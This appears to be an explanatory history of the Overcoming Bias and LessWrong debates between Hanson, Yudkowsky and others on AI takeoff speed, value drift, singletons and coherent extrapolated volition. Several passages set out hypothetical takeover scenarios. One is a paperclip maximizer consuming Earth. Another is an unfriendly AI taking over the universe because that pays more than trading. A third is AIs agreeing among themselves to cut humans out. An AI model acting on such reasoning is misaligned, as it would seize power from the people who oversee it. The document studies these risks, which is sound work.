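# Debates over emulations, AI and changing values on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, 2008–2016

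## The writers, the blogs and the ideas they argued with

Between November 2008 and June 2016 a small group of writers argued, mostly on blogs, about whether it matters if the minds that inherit the future want different things from the people alive now. Those minds might include copies of human brains running on computers and artificial intelligences with no human original. Robin Hanson, an economist, pointed out that descendants have always differed from their ancestors, and expected much of the coming change to continue that pattern. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on artificial intelligence, thought that minds with the wrong goals could build a future worth almost nothing, however clever and busy they were. Carl Shulman, Katja Grace and Scott Alexander joined the debate over the following years.

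The two sides disagree about whether it would be ordinary history or a disaster if our successors wanted things we do not, and a later conversation shows how quickly they can talk past each other. In Lantz's version, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson asks a speaker named Katja for one specific change in values that would be worrying. Katja offers AIs that "just want to make profit", and Hanson answers that people already want to make profit. Both remarks are reasonable, and the difficulty is the word "just". A shopkeeper who wants profit also wants lunch, friends and a good school for the children. An AI that wanted only profit would share a familiar value, but nobody would recognize its life. The dispute continues. Hanson published *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) on the day that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

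### Two blogs

Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 as a group blog about how people can bring their beliefs closer to reality. *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a notice from that month, listed Hanson, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the founders and described the blog as part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. According to the blog's *About* page, a few dozen people wrote for it, but most posts came from Hanson and Yudkowsky. The page also includes requests that commenters stay under 500 words and write no more than about two of the ten most recent comments. If similar limits applied in 2008, they would help explain why so many serious replies were separate posts.

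In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new sister site, LessWrong, where his old posts became the first content. The site went up in February and, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, let ordinary users post from 5 March. Unlike the older blog, LessWrong had threaded comments and voting, and anyone could start a discussion, so dozens of people could join an argument between two. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* puts the site's busiest years at 2011 to 2013, with more than 15,000 page views a day at the peak, and its low point at 2016–17. By then several of its best-known writers had left for blogs of their own.

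Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. In 2012 he wanted more time to write a book, so he brought in Grace, Shulman and Rob Wiblin as co-bloggers. The arrangement lasted about a year. In his post *Welcome Carl Shulman*, Hanson wrote that he had "often disagreed" with his new co-blogger.

### The writers

Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and was a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024. George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* page lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy, a doctorate in social science, and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He has worked since 1988 on prediction markets, where traders bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

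Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that he helped found in 2000 and that was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. He worked there on how to build a very capable AI that would treat people well.

Shulman worked at the same institute. He had previously worked at a hedge fund and a law firm, according to Fabiano and ignoranceprior's *Carl Shulman*. He wrote papers on AI risk, including one on why copied brains might form tightly coordinated "superorganisms".

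Grace was a student at the Australian National University around the time of the earlier exchanges. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Katja Grace* page also lists her as a past visiting fellow at the Oxford institute and the Singularity Institute. She later co-founded AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI is likely to develop.

Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes under a pseudonym. He posted on LessWrong as Yvain and finished medical school in 2012. According to the EA Forum's *Scott Alexander* entry, he started his blog, Slate Star Codex, in early 2013.

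These people mostly knew one another, and four of the five had held a post or a fellowship at one or both of the two institutes. They agreed on much that most readers would dispute, above all that machines able to do everything a human mind does are possible and worth planning for. Hanson and Yudkowsky differed in how they reasoned from there. Haggstrom (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, observed that Hanson likes to extend past trends, while Yudkowsky prefers to work out how something works and deduce what it would do in new conditions. Haggstrom, a statistician, leaned somewhat towards Yudkowsky but was not sure who was right. On values, too, Hanson looks at how far human values have already moved, while Yudkowsky looks at how a system with a fixed goal would behave.

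### The vocabulary

An **em**, short for brain emulation, is a computer program that copies a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. An em copied from a bookkeeper on Monday night would remember Monday's lunch, know how the ledgers work and dread the same client. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that once one such copy exists, another costs almost nothing beyond the hardware. Hanson expected ems to arrive before other forms of human-level AI and to transform the labor market. The starting point matters for the argument about values, because an em begins with a real person's values while an AI begins with whatever its makers managed to put in.

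A **terminal value** is something wanted for its own sake, and an **instrumental value** is something wanted as a means. Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a shopper who pockets the car keys to drive to the supermarket for chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, the shopper takes the keys out again, having wanted them only as a means of getting chocolate.

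A **utility function** is the formal version of terminal values: a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is. The agent then scores each action A by adding up the utility of every outcome O, weighted by the probability that the action leads to it:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

In Yudkowsky's example, an agent decides whether to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She has a 90% chance of living with the drug and a 30% chance without it, so giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. The agent gives her the penicillin. If the agent came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would withhold the drug because its probabilities had changed, even though its utility function was the same.

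The distinction between terminal and instrumental values matters for any claim that values have changed. Yudkowsky notes that two people who quarrel over banning guns may both want less crime and disagree only about what a ban would do. Some historical shifts in attitude could likewise have come from people learning new facts while their terminal values stayed the same. But he concedes that people cannot print out their own values and see which are terminal, and he calls the attempt "error-prone". Because the distinction is much less clear in actual people than in the formula, there is plenty of room to disagree about how much human values have changed.

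**Value drift** is change over time in what a person, family line, society or AI ultimately wants. The EA Forum entry on the subject gives the example of meeting a future self who has moved to the opposite end of the political spectrum. Some people would want to prevent that change, though the entry adds that the older self may simply have become wiser. It is also hard to say which changes count. In Lantz's conversation, Katja is happy to start enjoying different foods but would not want to lose the underlying value of having food she likes. In that sense, a person's values drift if they stop caring whether meals are pleasant, but not if they just come to prefer broccoli.

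A **paperclip maximizer** is an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* credits Yudkowsky with the first mention, on a mailing list. In Bostrom's 2003 paper, such a machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It bears people no malice, but they are made of material it can use, and its goal gives it no reason to leave them alone.

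Bostrom also argued that this machine, unlike a drifting human society, could keep its values for as long as it existed. An agent with one clear top goal has a reason to protect that goal, because the goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent comes to want something else. He applied this to good goals as well as bad ones, so a machine that started out friendly could be relied on not to remove its friendliness on purpose. He thought humans have competing drives and may have no top goal at all, so on this view their values drift. The argument depends on the AI having a clearly defined top goal, which Bostrom recommended as a design but did not claim every AI would have.

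A **singleton** is a single decision-making power with no effective rivals. A national government has a similar position within its own borders, where towns, firms and churches pursue their own ends but cannot overrule the state. A singleton would have that position over everyone within reach. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) counted a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a sufficiently powerful AI as possible examples, and thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

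Bostrom thought a good singleton could prevent arms races and block evolutionary pressures that push a population towards something dreadful. It could also stop rival colonists from using up the resources of space in a race to expand, a danger for which he relied on a 1998 model of Hanson's. But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it, and no neighbor is left to overtake it or take in its refugees. A singleton is therefore the natural way to hold values steady, but nothing outside it could correct a mistake about which values to keep.

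### Three questions that often ran together

The participants were arguing about at least three things: how quickly change would come and how few people would hold power when it did, whether values would change at all, and whether such a change in values would be bad.

Whether an AI takes over quickly, whether values change and whether that change is bad are separate questions. A single AI could take over in a week and then look after everything people care about. Values could also drift beyond recognition during a thousand peaceful years in which nobody seizes power. And a change, fast or slow, might be an improvement, as most people now think the abolition of slavery was.

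The questions became mixed together within days of the first debate. On 16 November 2008 Hanson published the post "Friendliness Factors", which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints with some of the comments. He listed conditions that increase the winner's lead in a technological race, such as unequal resources or fewer leaks of information between competitors. He argued that people who worried about one competitor dominating the next big innovation, and therefore about its "friendliness", should want more leaks and more shared standards.

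Yudkowsky objected that he did not use "Friendly" that way. He used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose terminal values reliably lead it to act well by human standards. A mind more powerful than every other could be entirely Friendly, in his view, if it did not go around "killing people or telling them what to do". He said the post was really about whether a takeoff would be local or global. Hanson apologized and reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then accepted every factor on the list as helping to determine how much, and how soon, anyone needs to worry about Friendliness.

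The speed of AI progress and the quality of an AI's values were easy to confuse because speed affects how much depends on a system's goals, even though it doesn't make those goals good or bad. If one system improves itself until it outclasses the rest of the world combined, a scenario the bloggers nicknamed "foom", then its values determine nearly everything. If thousands of firms and emulations advance side by side, a system with odd values has to trade and compromise with the rest. Someone who doubts foom will therefore tend to find talk of perfecting an AI's values overwrought, and may never consider whether a world run on alien values would be bad.

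Yudkowsky's strongest claim about how bad a change in values could be was that value is fragile. If even one of several components of what humans care about were lost, he argued, the future could be nearly worthless. His proposed remedy, coherent extrapolated volition, was for an AI to act on what humanity would agree in wanting if it knew more and had thought longer. Hanson's reply about profit in Lantz's conversation shows that profit is an old value, but it does not address the fragility claim or what a world with no other values would be like.

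Someone can expect engineers to build AI well and still dislike where society is heading. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* argues that even if AIs were as well aligned with humans as humans are with one another, value drift would remain a problem, and AI would only speed it up.

### Timeline

The seven exchanges overlap. The arguments about drift and about competition continued for years in scattered posts, so their dates are less precise than those of the other exchanges.

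| Date | Exchange |
|---|---|
| November–December 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate the speed of AI takeoff on Overcoming Bias, starting with Hanson's "Fund UberTool?" on 12 November |
| December 2008 | The same two writers argue over heritage and control of the future |
| January 2009 | Yudkowsky posts "Value is Fragile" on the 29th, and others reply |
| October 2009 | Hanson argues for relying on law instead of shared values |
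| From 2009 | Several writers dispute whether human values differ and drift as much as AI values would |
| November 2008 to July 2014 | Hanson, Shulman and later Alexander, in "Meditations on Moloch", consider what competition does to values, including those of ems |
| To June 2016 | Reviewers respond to Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which Oxford University Press publishes in June |

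## Why the speed of AI takeoff decided how much values mattered

In the last weeks of 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly about growth rates, which affect how much anyone's values matter. If one AI outgrows everything else, its designers get only one try at choosing its goals, but a badly chosen goal does much less damage in a world of many rivals.

On 18 November Hanson put the chance at less than 1% that one hand-coded AI would jump without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He read Yudkowsky as putting it above 10%. In posts that the two later collected, they agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should work on making it friendly. Hanson also expected fast change. Extrapolating from earlier jumps in growth, such as the arrival of farming and industry, he thought the next economy might double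 every week to month. At one doubling a month, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten months. But he doubted that all this growth would happen inside a single project.

### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, pitching to a venture capitalist a set of tools that are good for improving one another. UberTool plans to keep the main improvements to itself and use each version to build the next until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He noted that tools often improve one another, but that these bursts of improvement usually run out, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

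The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that tried to do this. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. The team had foreseen a great deal but displaced nobody, and by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had scattered.

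Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart's team much. Useful tools need thousands of small insights, he argued, and those accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Information also leaks. Farming and industry spread partly because people copied them, so the pioneers gained only a moderate advantage. If AI develops the same way, a small AI team is about as unlikely to rule the world as Engelbart's was, and its values matter about as much as those of any other successful firm.

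Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his loop of improvements was too weak. He borrowed a quantity from nuclear physics, the multiplication factor k, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that split another. A reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, reached a k of only 1.0006, which was enough to double its neutron output every two minutes, but at 0.9994 the reaction would have died out.

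On this account, Engelbart was far below the threshold. Suppose better software seems to make a writer 20% more productive, but nearly all of the gain comes from easier typing, and the thinking that produces new inventions improves by only 2%. That adds very little to the next round of improvement. A small team also gets most of its progress from outside. If it creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work becomes a 0.5% improvement overall. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that did its own research would be different, because it would be improving the same abilities it used to make improvements.

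Haggstrom was not sure that this answered the Engelbart example. Writing may take up 2% of research, so a better word processor cannot help much, while an AI's thinking might make up 90%. But once the thinking is fast, outside logistics may limit the pace of research. If 2% of a job becomes instantaneous, the whole job goes 1.02 times as fast. If 90% does, the job goes ten times as fast, and it can go faster only if the AI also finds ways to shrink the remaining tenth. Haggstrom allowed that it might, but asked why the same could not be said of the word processor. Even a tenfold gain, though, could be decisive against rivals who did not have it.

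### Deep insights or a mass of detail

Yudkowsky's main evidence that small changes to a mind can have enormous effects was the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and separated some five million years ago, which is not long for evolution to build complex new machinery. Yet only humans do science or take part in the economy. If a few late design changes produced this difference, a few more changes to an unimpressive AI under development might make it dominant. In 2008 he called this only a light suggestion, since a long cascade of adaptations could also explain the gap.

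Hanson agreed that humans had outcompeted every other species, but he thought this was because other species, such as chimpanzees, could not copy the new kind of brain, since species do not exchange genes. People copy one another constantly, so he asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from spreading to the rest.

Yudkowsky answered that AI designs differ too much for one system to use what a differently structured system has learned, and that programmers in 2008 did not buy ready-made knowledge to plug into a new AI. Biological humans would be even worse off, he argued, because they cannot install an improved cortex. Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies often begin with many incompatible designs and then settle on common standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share.

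They also disagreed about the mathematics of self-improvement. Yudkowsky's idea was to make the rate of progress depend on what the system has already achieved instead of on elapsed time. Ordinary exponential growth, y = eᵗ, has the rate dy/dt = eᵗ. Putting y in place of t gives:

dy/dt = eʸ, so y = −ln(C − t)

This curve goes to infinity at the finite time C. Yudkowsky did not claim that a real AI would follow it, and he pointed out that most self-improving programs stall. For example, a compiler that optimizes its own code gets faster once and then stops improving. He predicted that self-improvement would either stay flat or explode, with only a narrow range in between where it would look smooth.

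Hanson found this unpersuasive. He argued that in real economies dozens of factors speed one another up, yet the total still usually grows at a steady exponential rate. Anyone who picks two of these factors and ignores diminishing returns can build a model that predicts explosive growth. He also asked how many deep insights remained to be found. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it by a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world.

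### Twenty orders of magnitude

In "What Core Argument?", on 10 December, Hanson took Yudkowsky to be asking people to believe that an AI could grow by over twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week. He reasoned that an AI able to take over a world of about ten billion people must be about ten orders of magnitude more capable than one person, and that it would start out far less capable than one person. Hanson called this growth sixty doublings, but twenty orders of magnitude is closer to 66, or one doubling every two and a half hours for a week.

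Yudkowsky said this did not sound right, except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). He instead sketched "some number of years" to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement (about 7 to 20 doublings) to reach nanotechnology, then some more. This claim is much weaker than the one Hanson attacked, but it still requires one project to improve a hundredfold to a millionfold before anyone else catches up.

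Yudkowsky argued that such a gain could come from fixing the visible flaws in human thinking. He guessed that scientists spend so much time on red herrings and pet theories that removing the waste would speed up the mental part of their work at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he could see a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

The next day Yudkowsky explained why he did not much care whether a foom took a week. A processor running at 2 GHz performs two billion steps a second, one after another. Multiplying by the number of seconds gives:

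| Period | Seconds | Serial steps at 2 GHz | Yudkowsky's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 6.0 × 10⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Two years | 6.3 × 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ |
| One century | 3.2 × 10⁹ | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ |

A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, far slower than a computer runs. Counted in computer operations, a century is only about four orders of magnitude longer than a week, a range Yudkowsky called a narrow window. He saw no reason to expect the number of steps in self-improvement to produce a pace that people would find comfortable. This is a fair warning against assuming a gradual takeoff. But the count only measures how much thinking fits into a week, and the pace also depends on how much thinking an improvement takes and how long the AI must wait for experiments and factories.

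Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if the foom took two years, because it depended on one project pulling away from the rest. Hanson objected that if others noticed the AI after one year, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of. Hanson had also said earlier that the key comparison was between the length of the takeoff and one team's lead over another. If rivals are two months behind and can copy what they see, two years gives them plenty of time to catch up. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds for a two-year foom only if the leader's advantage grows faster than its methods spread to rivals.

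### Whether expecting a single winner starts a war

In "Total Tech Wars" on 29 November, Hanson warned about the belief that one side will win everything. If a group decides that its opponents want total victory, it has reason to share nothing, suppress dissent and put every resource into winning first. Its opponents then have reason to do the same. A total war, he wrote, "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". He wanted em companies to seek profits and depend on one another, and he asked people not to start a war by talking carelessly about one.

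Yudkowsky objected that he had never used such an inflammatory phrase, and argued that Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy works only under certain conditions. If technology advances smoothly enough, nobody can pull far ahead even by hoarding discoveries. If progress is somewhat steeper, a hoarder can win but sharing prevents it, and in that case people's expectations matter. If there are cliffs, one discovery can give somebody the option of taking over even if everyone has shared until then. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology was probably in the middle case and that AI had cliffs.

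In his example, an unfriendly AI is the only party with nanotechnology. It can gain 10 units of utility by trading or 1,000 by taking over the universe, so it takes over. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the AI is sure to win. Hanson did not deny that an AI in that position might fight, but he said that anyone who thinks AI is far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology needs a very good argument, and that he was still waiting for one.

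Yudkowsky's next post, "Singletons Rule OK", defended having a single winner, or singleton. He found a future without one abhorrent. Drawing on Hanson's own papers on space colonization, he worried that many powers able to attack one another would spend vast resources on defense and race to use up the stars, and that most of the future would go to whoever spread fastest. He added that with no overall authority, a sadist could fill a private star system with captive minds and torture them, so reliably preventing slavery would require some rule that holds everywhere.

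That rule does not have to come from an AI. If minds could not improve themselves fast enough to take over, Yudkowsky would try to create a society of uploaded people under a constitution, with majority control of the computer system they lived in.

Hanson granted that a singleton might be desirable "if we could choose the sort we wanted", but he objected to the war that creating one might require. Announcing a plan to build an AI that would take over the world sounded to him like declaring war on everyone else, however benevolent the AI. Yudkowsky answered that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket. Hanson replied that a person who steps on an ant may not think of it as war, but is in trouble if the ant turns out to be able to fight back. A project that overestimates its chances could therefore cause a serious conflict and gain nothing. This is a good reason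 for a project to be cautious about what it announces, but it has no bearing on whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly.

Hanson conceded much more in "Stuck In Throat", on 30 November. He summarized Yudkowsky's case as he understood it: an AI goes from much stupider than humans to much smarter in under a week, nobody can then contain it, and nobody knows its goals without careful proof. On this view, if others cannot be stopped from trying, the only reasonable strategy is to be first with an AI whose goals are known and well chosen. Hanson disputed the steps leading to that conclusion, above all the speed, but not the conclusion itself. He told Yudkowsky in a comment that, given those assumptions, "I might well join your coalition".

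On 5 December Hanson separated two worries that people had been calling "friendliness": how the winners of a technological race will treat the losers, and whether the new minds will cooperate with the people who made them. Yudkowsky immediately replied that his concern was the second. Hanson thought developers who took the danger seriously would isolate their AIs, test their values and slow down near human level. Yudkowsky did not think tests on a weak AI could show what a much stronger version would do. Their disagreement about testing also depends partly on speed, since a gradual takeoff gives people more systems to test and more time to correct them.

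Even so, competition among AIs would not by itself protect human interests. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs might keep pace with one another and still leave people far behind. If none of them cared about people, they could all gain by agreeing to cut humans out. In reply, Hanson relied on property rights and other institutions that the new minds would need among themselves. He did not think selfishness would stop them from cooperating.

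Shulman raised the further difficulty that a singleton does not require a foom, in an exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint with the main debate. In Hanson's em economy, owners would sometimes have to evict millions of copies whose skills had become obsolete. Shulman thought this implied powerful ways of controlling ems, which a government with a six-month lead might use to take over the world. He asked Hanson for a probability. Hanson replied that repossessing hardware and checking job candidates for a peaceful work history were not remotely enough to produce a world dictatorship, and asked for a detailed model. Shulman said he had one but would need several posts to explain it. They did not settle whether someone who gives foom a probability below 1% should also give a singleton a probability below 1%.

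### The Jane Street debate

In June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street, a trading firm. By then they had narrowed the dispute to whether a mind's power comes mainly from its architecture (the overall design that lets it learn) or its content (the many particular things it knows and can do).

Yudkowsky argued that a mind's abilities depend mainly on its architecture. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of it junk by his estimate, and has some 30,000 genes for the whole body, so he reasoned that the brain's basic design could not be very long. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to build an AI, and probably not a hundred. Hanson asked the audience to imagine a better-planned New York in the desert. Few people would move there, because a city is valuable mostly for the people and businesses already in it. He thought a mind was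 similar, and that an AI built in a basement would start hopelessly far behind the rest of the world.

Hanson also cited the example of Edinburgh, which gained something from its early place in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. When farming spread, perhaps half the change came from farmers moving into new territory and half from locals who copied them and interbred with them. Yudkowsky thought AI projects were more like species, since each mostly wrote its own code and used little that the others had learned.

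In the transcript in Hanson and Yudkowsky, neither man changed his mind about which picture was right. But Hanson opened by saying there was a chance Yudkowsky was correct and that "somebody ought to be working on that chance". They disagreed about how likely a foom was, and so about how many people should treat an AI's values as decisive.

### How the forecasts held up

In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo (Ngo and Yudkowsky 2021), Yudkowsky said that his views had changed a lot because of deep learning and AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. He said he had concentrated on self-improvement in 2008 because it was his strongest answer to Hanson, and had missed a duller way for Hanson to be wrong, which was "throwing 10,000 TPUs [Google's AI chips] at something and actually getting progress". Capabilities grew quickly without any AI rewriting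 itself.

Yudkowsky stood by the foom argument, saying it had always been about how far an AI could go once it was capable enough, and that a sufficiently smart AI outside human control would still foom. Ngo replied that the old argument had an unstated premise that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant. Adding that premise, he said, turned a correct argument about the wrong subject into an incorrect argument. Yudkowsky replied "Sure" and said he had since learned to state such premises out loud.

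The 2008 posts are more specific than either man's summary of them. Yudkowsky described a path in which researchers push an AI smoothly up to average human ability while the AI contributes little to its own improvement. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him "to some degree". Much of the progress since then has looked like that path. He also expected that such an AI would not keep improving smoothly past the level of a very smart human without an intelligence explosion. AI has only recently become capable enough to test that prediction.

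Hanson's record is mixed too. He expected brain emulations to come first, and they have not. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, but language models learn in a way much like that. He also said that an AI would need to inherit much of what humans already know, and language models do get this knowledge from human writing. He was also right about sharing, since many developers now start from a trained model that another company has released. Yudkowsky had thought such sharing impractical for AIs of different designs. By 2025 Hanson was also disputing the argument about values itself, as the title of his post "If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?" suggests.

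Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in November 2026 that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied. AI does a growing share of the research at the leading companies. So the feedback Yudkowsky described has begun, but in several companies at once, which is closer to what Hanson expected. The gap between companies may be larger than public scores show, because they have stronger models they have not released. Even a two-month lead, which is small in business, would give an AI about 10¹⁶ serial steps by Yudkowsky's count.

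## The December 2008 exchange over heritage and control

After he and Hanson had argued about growth rates for a month, Yudkowsky suggested looking deeper for the source of their disagreement. Hanson tried to do so on 9 December 2008 in a post called "Two Visions Of Heritage". Over the following week they argued directly about values, and about who, if anyone, should decide what those values become.

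### Two pictures of what people hand on

Hanson used "heritage" to mean all the useful innovations that the past has left to the present: the design of cells and bodies, the design of human minds, and the habits of hunting, farming and industrial economies. He thought that most of this heritage is content, made up of many separate pieces that competition has produced and kept, and that these pieces contain values as well as beliefs. For example, a farmer's child might learn when to sow and learn to value hard work from the same lessons.

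Older layers of this heritage grow more slowly than newer ones, so people switch to the newer ones when they can, as they did when farming replaced hunting. Hanson thought that within a century people might switch from biological brains to manufactured hardware and become ems. Ems would depend much less on biology and the habits of hunters and farmers, but they would still depend heavily on the human mind and industry. Later, people might make AIs by moving the content of minds into new architectures.

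Hanson expected values to keep changing indefinitely as the heritage accumulated, and he thought people today could help the future mainly by avoiding disasters and adding to that heritage. In his view, a few people alive today might survive into the far future as ems, living as "ancients" on the margins of worlds that others run, with limited property rights to support them.

Hanson then described Yudkowsky's view in the language of the Bible. In his telling, a blind creator, evolution, eventually makes creatures who can see and love. A team of geniuses, probably already alive, designs an AI that improves itself, takes over the world and forever loves what the team told it to love. The AI works almost everything out from scratch, so it can erase the older heritage more thoroughly than the Flood did. The universe gets "a God to rule us all" if the team is wise, and a vast random horror if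 it is unwise. Hanson contrasted this saga with his own "dry account" of small individuals shaped by impersonal competition, and asked how anyone could begin to compare the two.

Yudkowsky replied that the description did not represent his views "even poorly", and Hanson offered to correct any errors Yudkowsky pointed out. Two days later, Yudkowsky made clear that the worst error was the idea that the team would choose what the AI loves. The description was more accurate about the stakes, since Yudkowsky did think that a single misstep by the builders could be fatal.

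### A good that nobody aims at

In the same comment Yudkowsky remarked that Hanson did not seem very upset about values changing. He asked for an example of a change that might occur, and whether any change would strike Hanson as an overwhelming disaster. He followed this with an argument. With its unstated steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. How good a future is, from your point of view, depends on how much it contains of what you value.
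2. Agents push the future towards what they themselves value.
3. If few future agents share your utility function, few of them will be trying to produce what you value.
4. The future will therefore contain little of it, unless some of it comes about when hardly anyone is aiming at it.
5. So anyone who is content with such a future should be able to name a good that will exist even though almost nobody values it for its own sake.

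Yudkowsky concluded that if Hanson could not name anything, Hanson had described a universe empty of value, and people should take almost any risk to prevent it.

Some goods might pass the test in step 5. Traders who cared only about profit would still need accurate beliefs, so their world would contain a lot of knowledge even if none of them loved truth. They might keep their promises while doing so was profitable. It is much harder to see why they would produce jokes or music if no customers enjoyed them.

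Hanson replied briefly that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. As an example of a change, he suggested that ems might be only mildly upset at death if many recent copies of them were still alive. He could see why they would feel that way, and it did not seem "a terrible thing" to him.

This answers Yudkowsky's first request well. If an em makes a copy on Monday and ends on Tuesday, a day of memories disappears, but its friends still have someone who knows them and its work goes on. Most of the usual reasons for dreading death are missing. But that also makes it doubtful that any terminal value has changed. A person with ordinary values might feel the same way in that situation, just as the shopper in Yudkowsky's earlier example put the car keys back after learning there was no chocolate to buy.

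The example also changes only one attitude, so the em can still love its family and enjoy its dinner. Yudkowsky had asked about a future in which almost nobody shares one's values, and Hanson named neither a good that would survive there nor a change that he would call a disaster. Saying that he was only making a forecast does not help, because an accurate forecast can describe a terrible future.

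Yudkowsky's argument, which he introduced with the word "naively", also has gaps. "Few agents share your utility function" could mean that few have exactly your values, or that few have anything like them. The argument works only with the second meaning, because no two living people want exactly the same things, yet each can find plenty to value in a world that other people mostly run. It is not obvious that the minds Hanson pictured, which add to what they inherit, would come to have values that different.

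The conclusion about risk also assumes that nothing is worse than emptiness. Suppose a good future is worth 1 and an empty one 0. A gamble with probability p of the good future, and emptiness otherwise, is worth p, so any chance at all is worth taking. But if a failed gamble could lead to a future worth −1, its value is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is positive only if p is above one half. Yudkowsky himself had described such a future nine days earlier, when he wrote about a sadist with a star system full of captive minds.

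### What Yudkowsky said he wanted to build

On 11 December Yudkowsky answered the biblical version with *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions without arguments, though he said he disliked presenting them that way. The list includes two ways a foom could go. In the default case, researchers with a shallow understanding build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift as it does so. Eventually it becomes smart enough to guarantee that further changes will preserve its goals, and the values it has at that point stay fixed forever.

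He hoped the builders would understand enough to guarantee from the beginning that the AI's values would stay the same, even after a billion modifications in a row. The guarantee would apply to the standard by which the AI searches for actions, because nobody could guarantee all the consequences of those actions.

So Yudkowsky's bad future also contains value drift, but the drift is brief and stops at an arbitrary place. In Hanson's future the drift never stops, and competition keeps influencing its direction.

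Yudkowsky insisted most strongly that the builders must not give the AI their personal values or a collection of things they happen to approve of, such as libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. He had said this "over and over", and could not understand how anyone who had paid attention to him could think otherwise.

He did have preferences about the result. He described himself as strongly individualistic, and said his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He imagined a good superintelligence as one that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background and vanish when nobody needed it. But he did not think he was allowed to program even this into the AI. He thought such a system was no more "a God to rule us all" than the fact that people now age and die.

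### Coherent extrapolated volition

The proposal behind this restraint came from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has not really helped him.

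Working out Fred's volition about the boxes takes only one extra fact. Working out what he would want the code of an AI to do is much harder, especially as Fred turns out to be a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He would need years of education and would have to consider moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict where such a process would lead, for everybody, using detailed knowledge of people's minds. He summed up the procedure in a sentence that he called poetic, and then explained it clause by clause:

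| Clause | What the AI should do | Yudkowsky's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | Correct mistakes of fact | Fred would ask for box B |
| "thought faster" | Allow for more and better thinking | After another week's thought, someone would drop an elaborate plan for getting a banana and use three ropes and a teddy bear |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Discount motives that a person would disown | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it |
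| "had grown up farther together" | Include the influence people would have on one another | The AI should not predict what Fred would become alone in a padded cell |
| "converges rather than diverges" | Leave options open where the prediction scatters | Some futures depend on decisions that humanity has not made yet |
| "cohere rather than interfere" | Weigh the strength and clarity of wishes as well as their number | A strong, clear preference of 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one of 60% |
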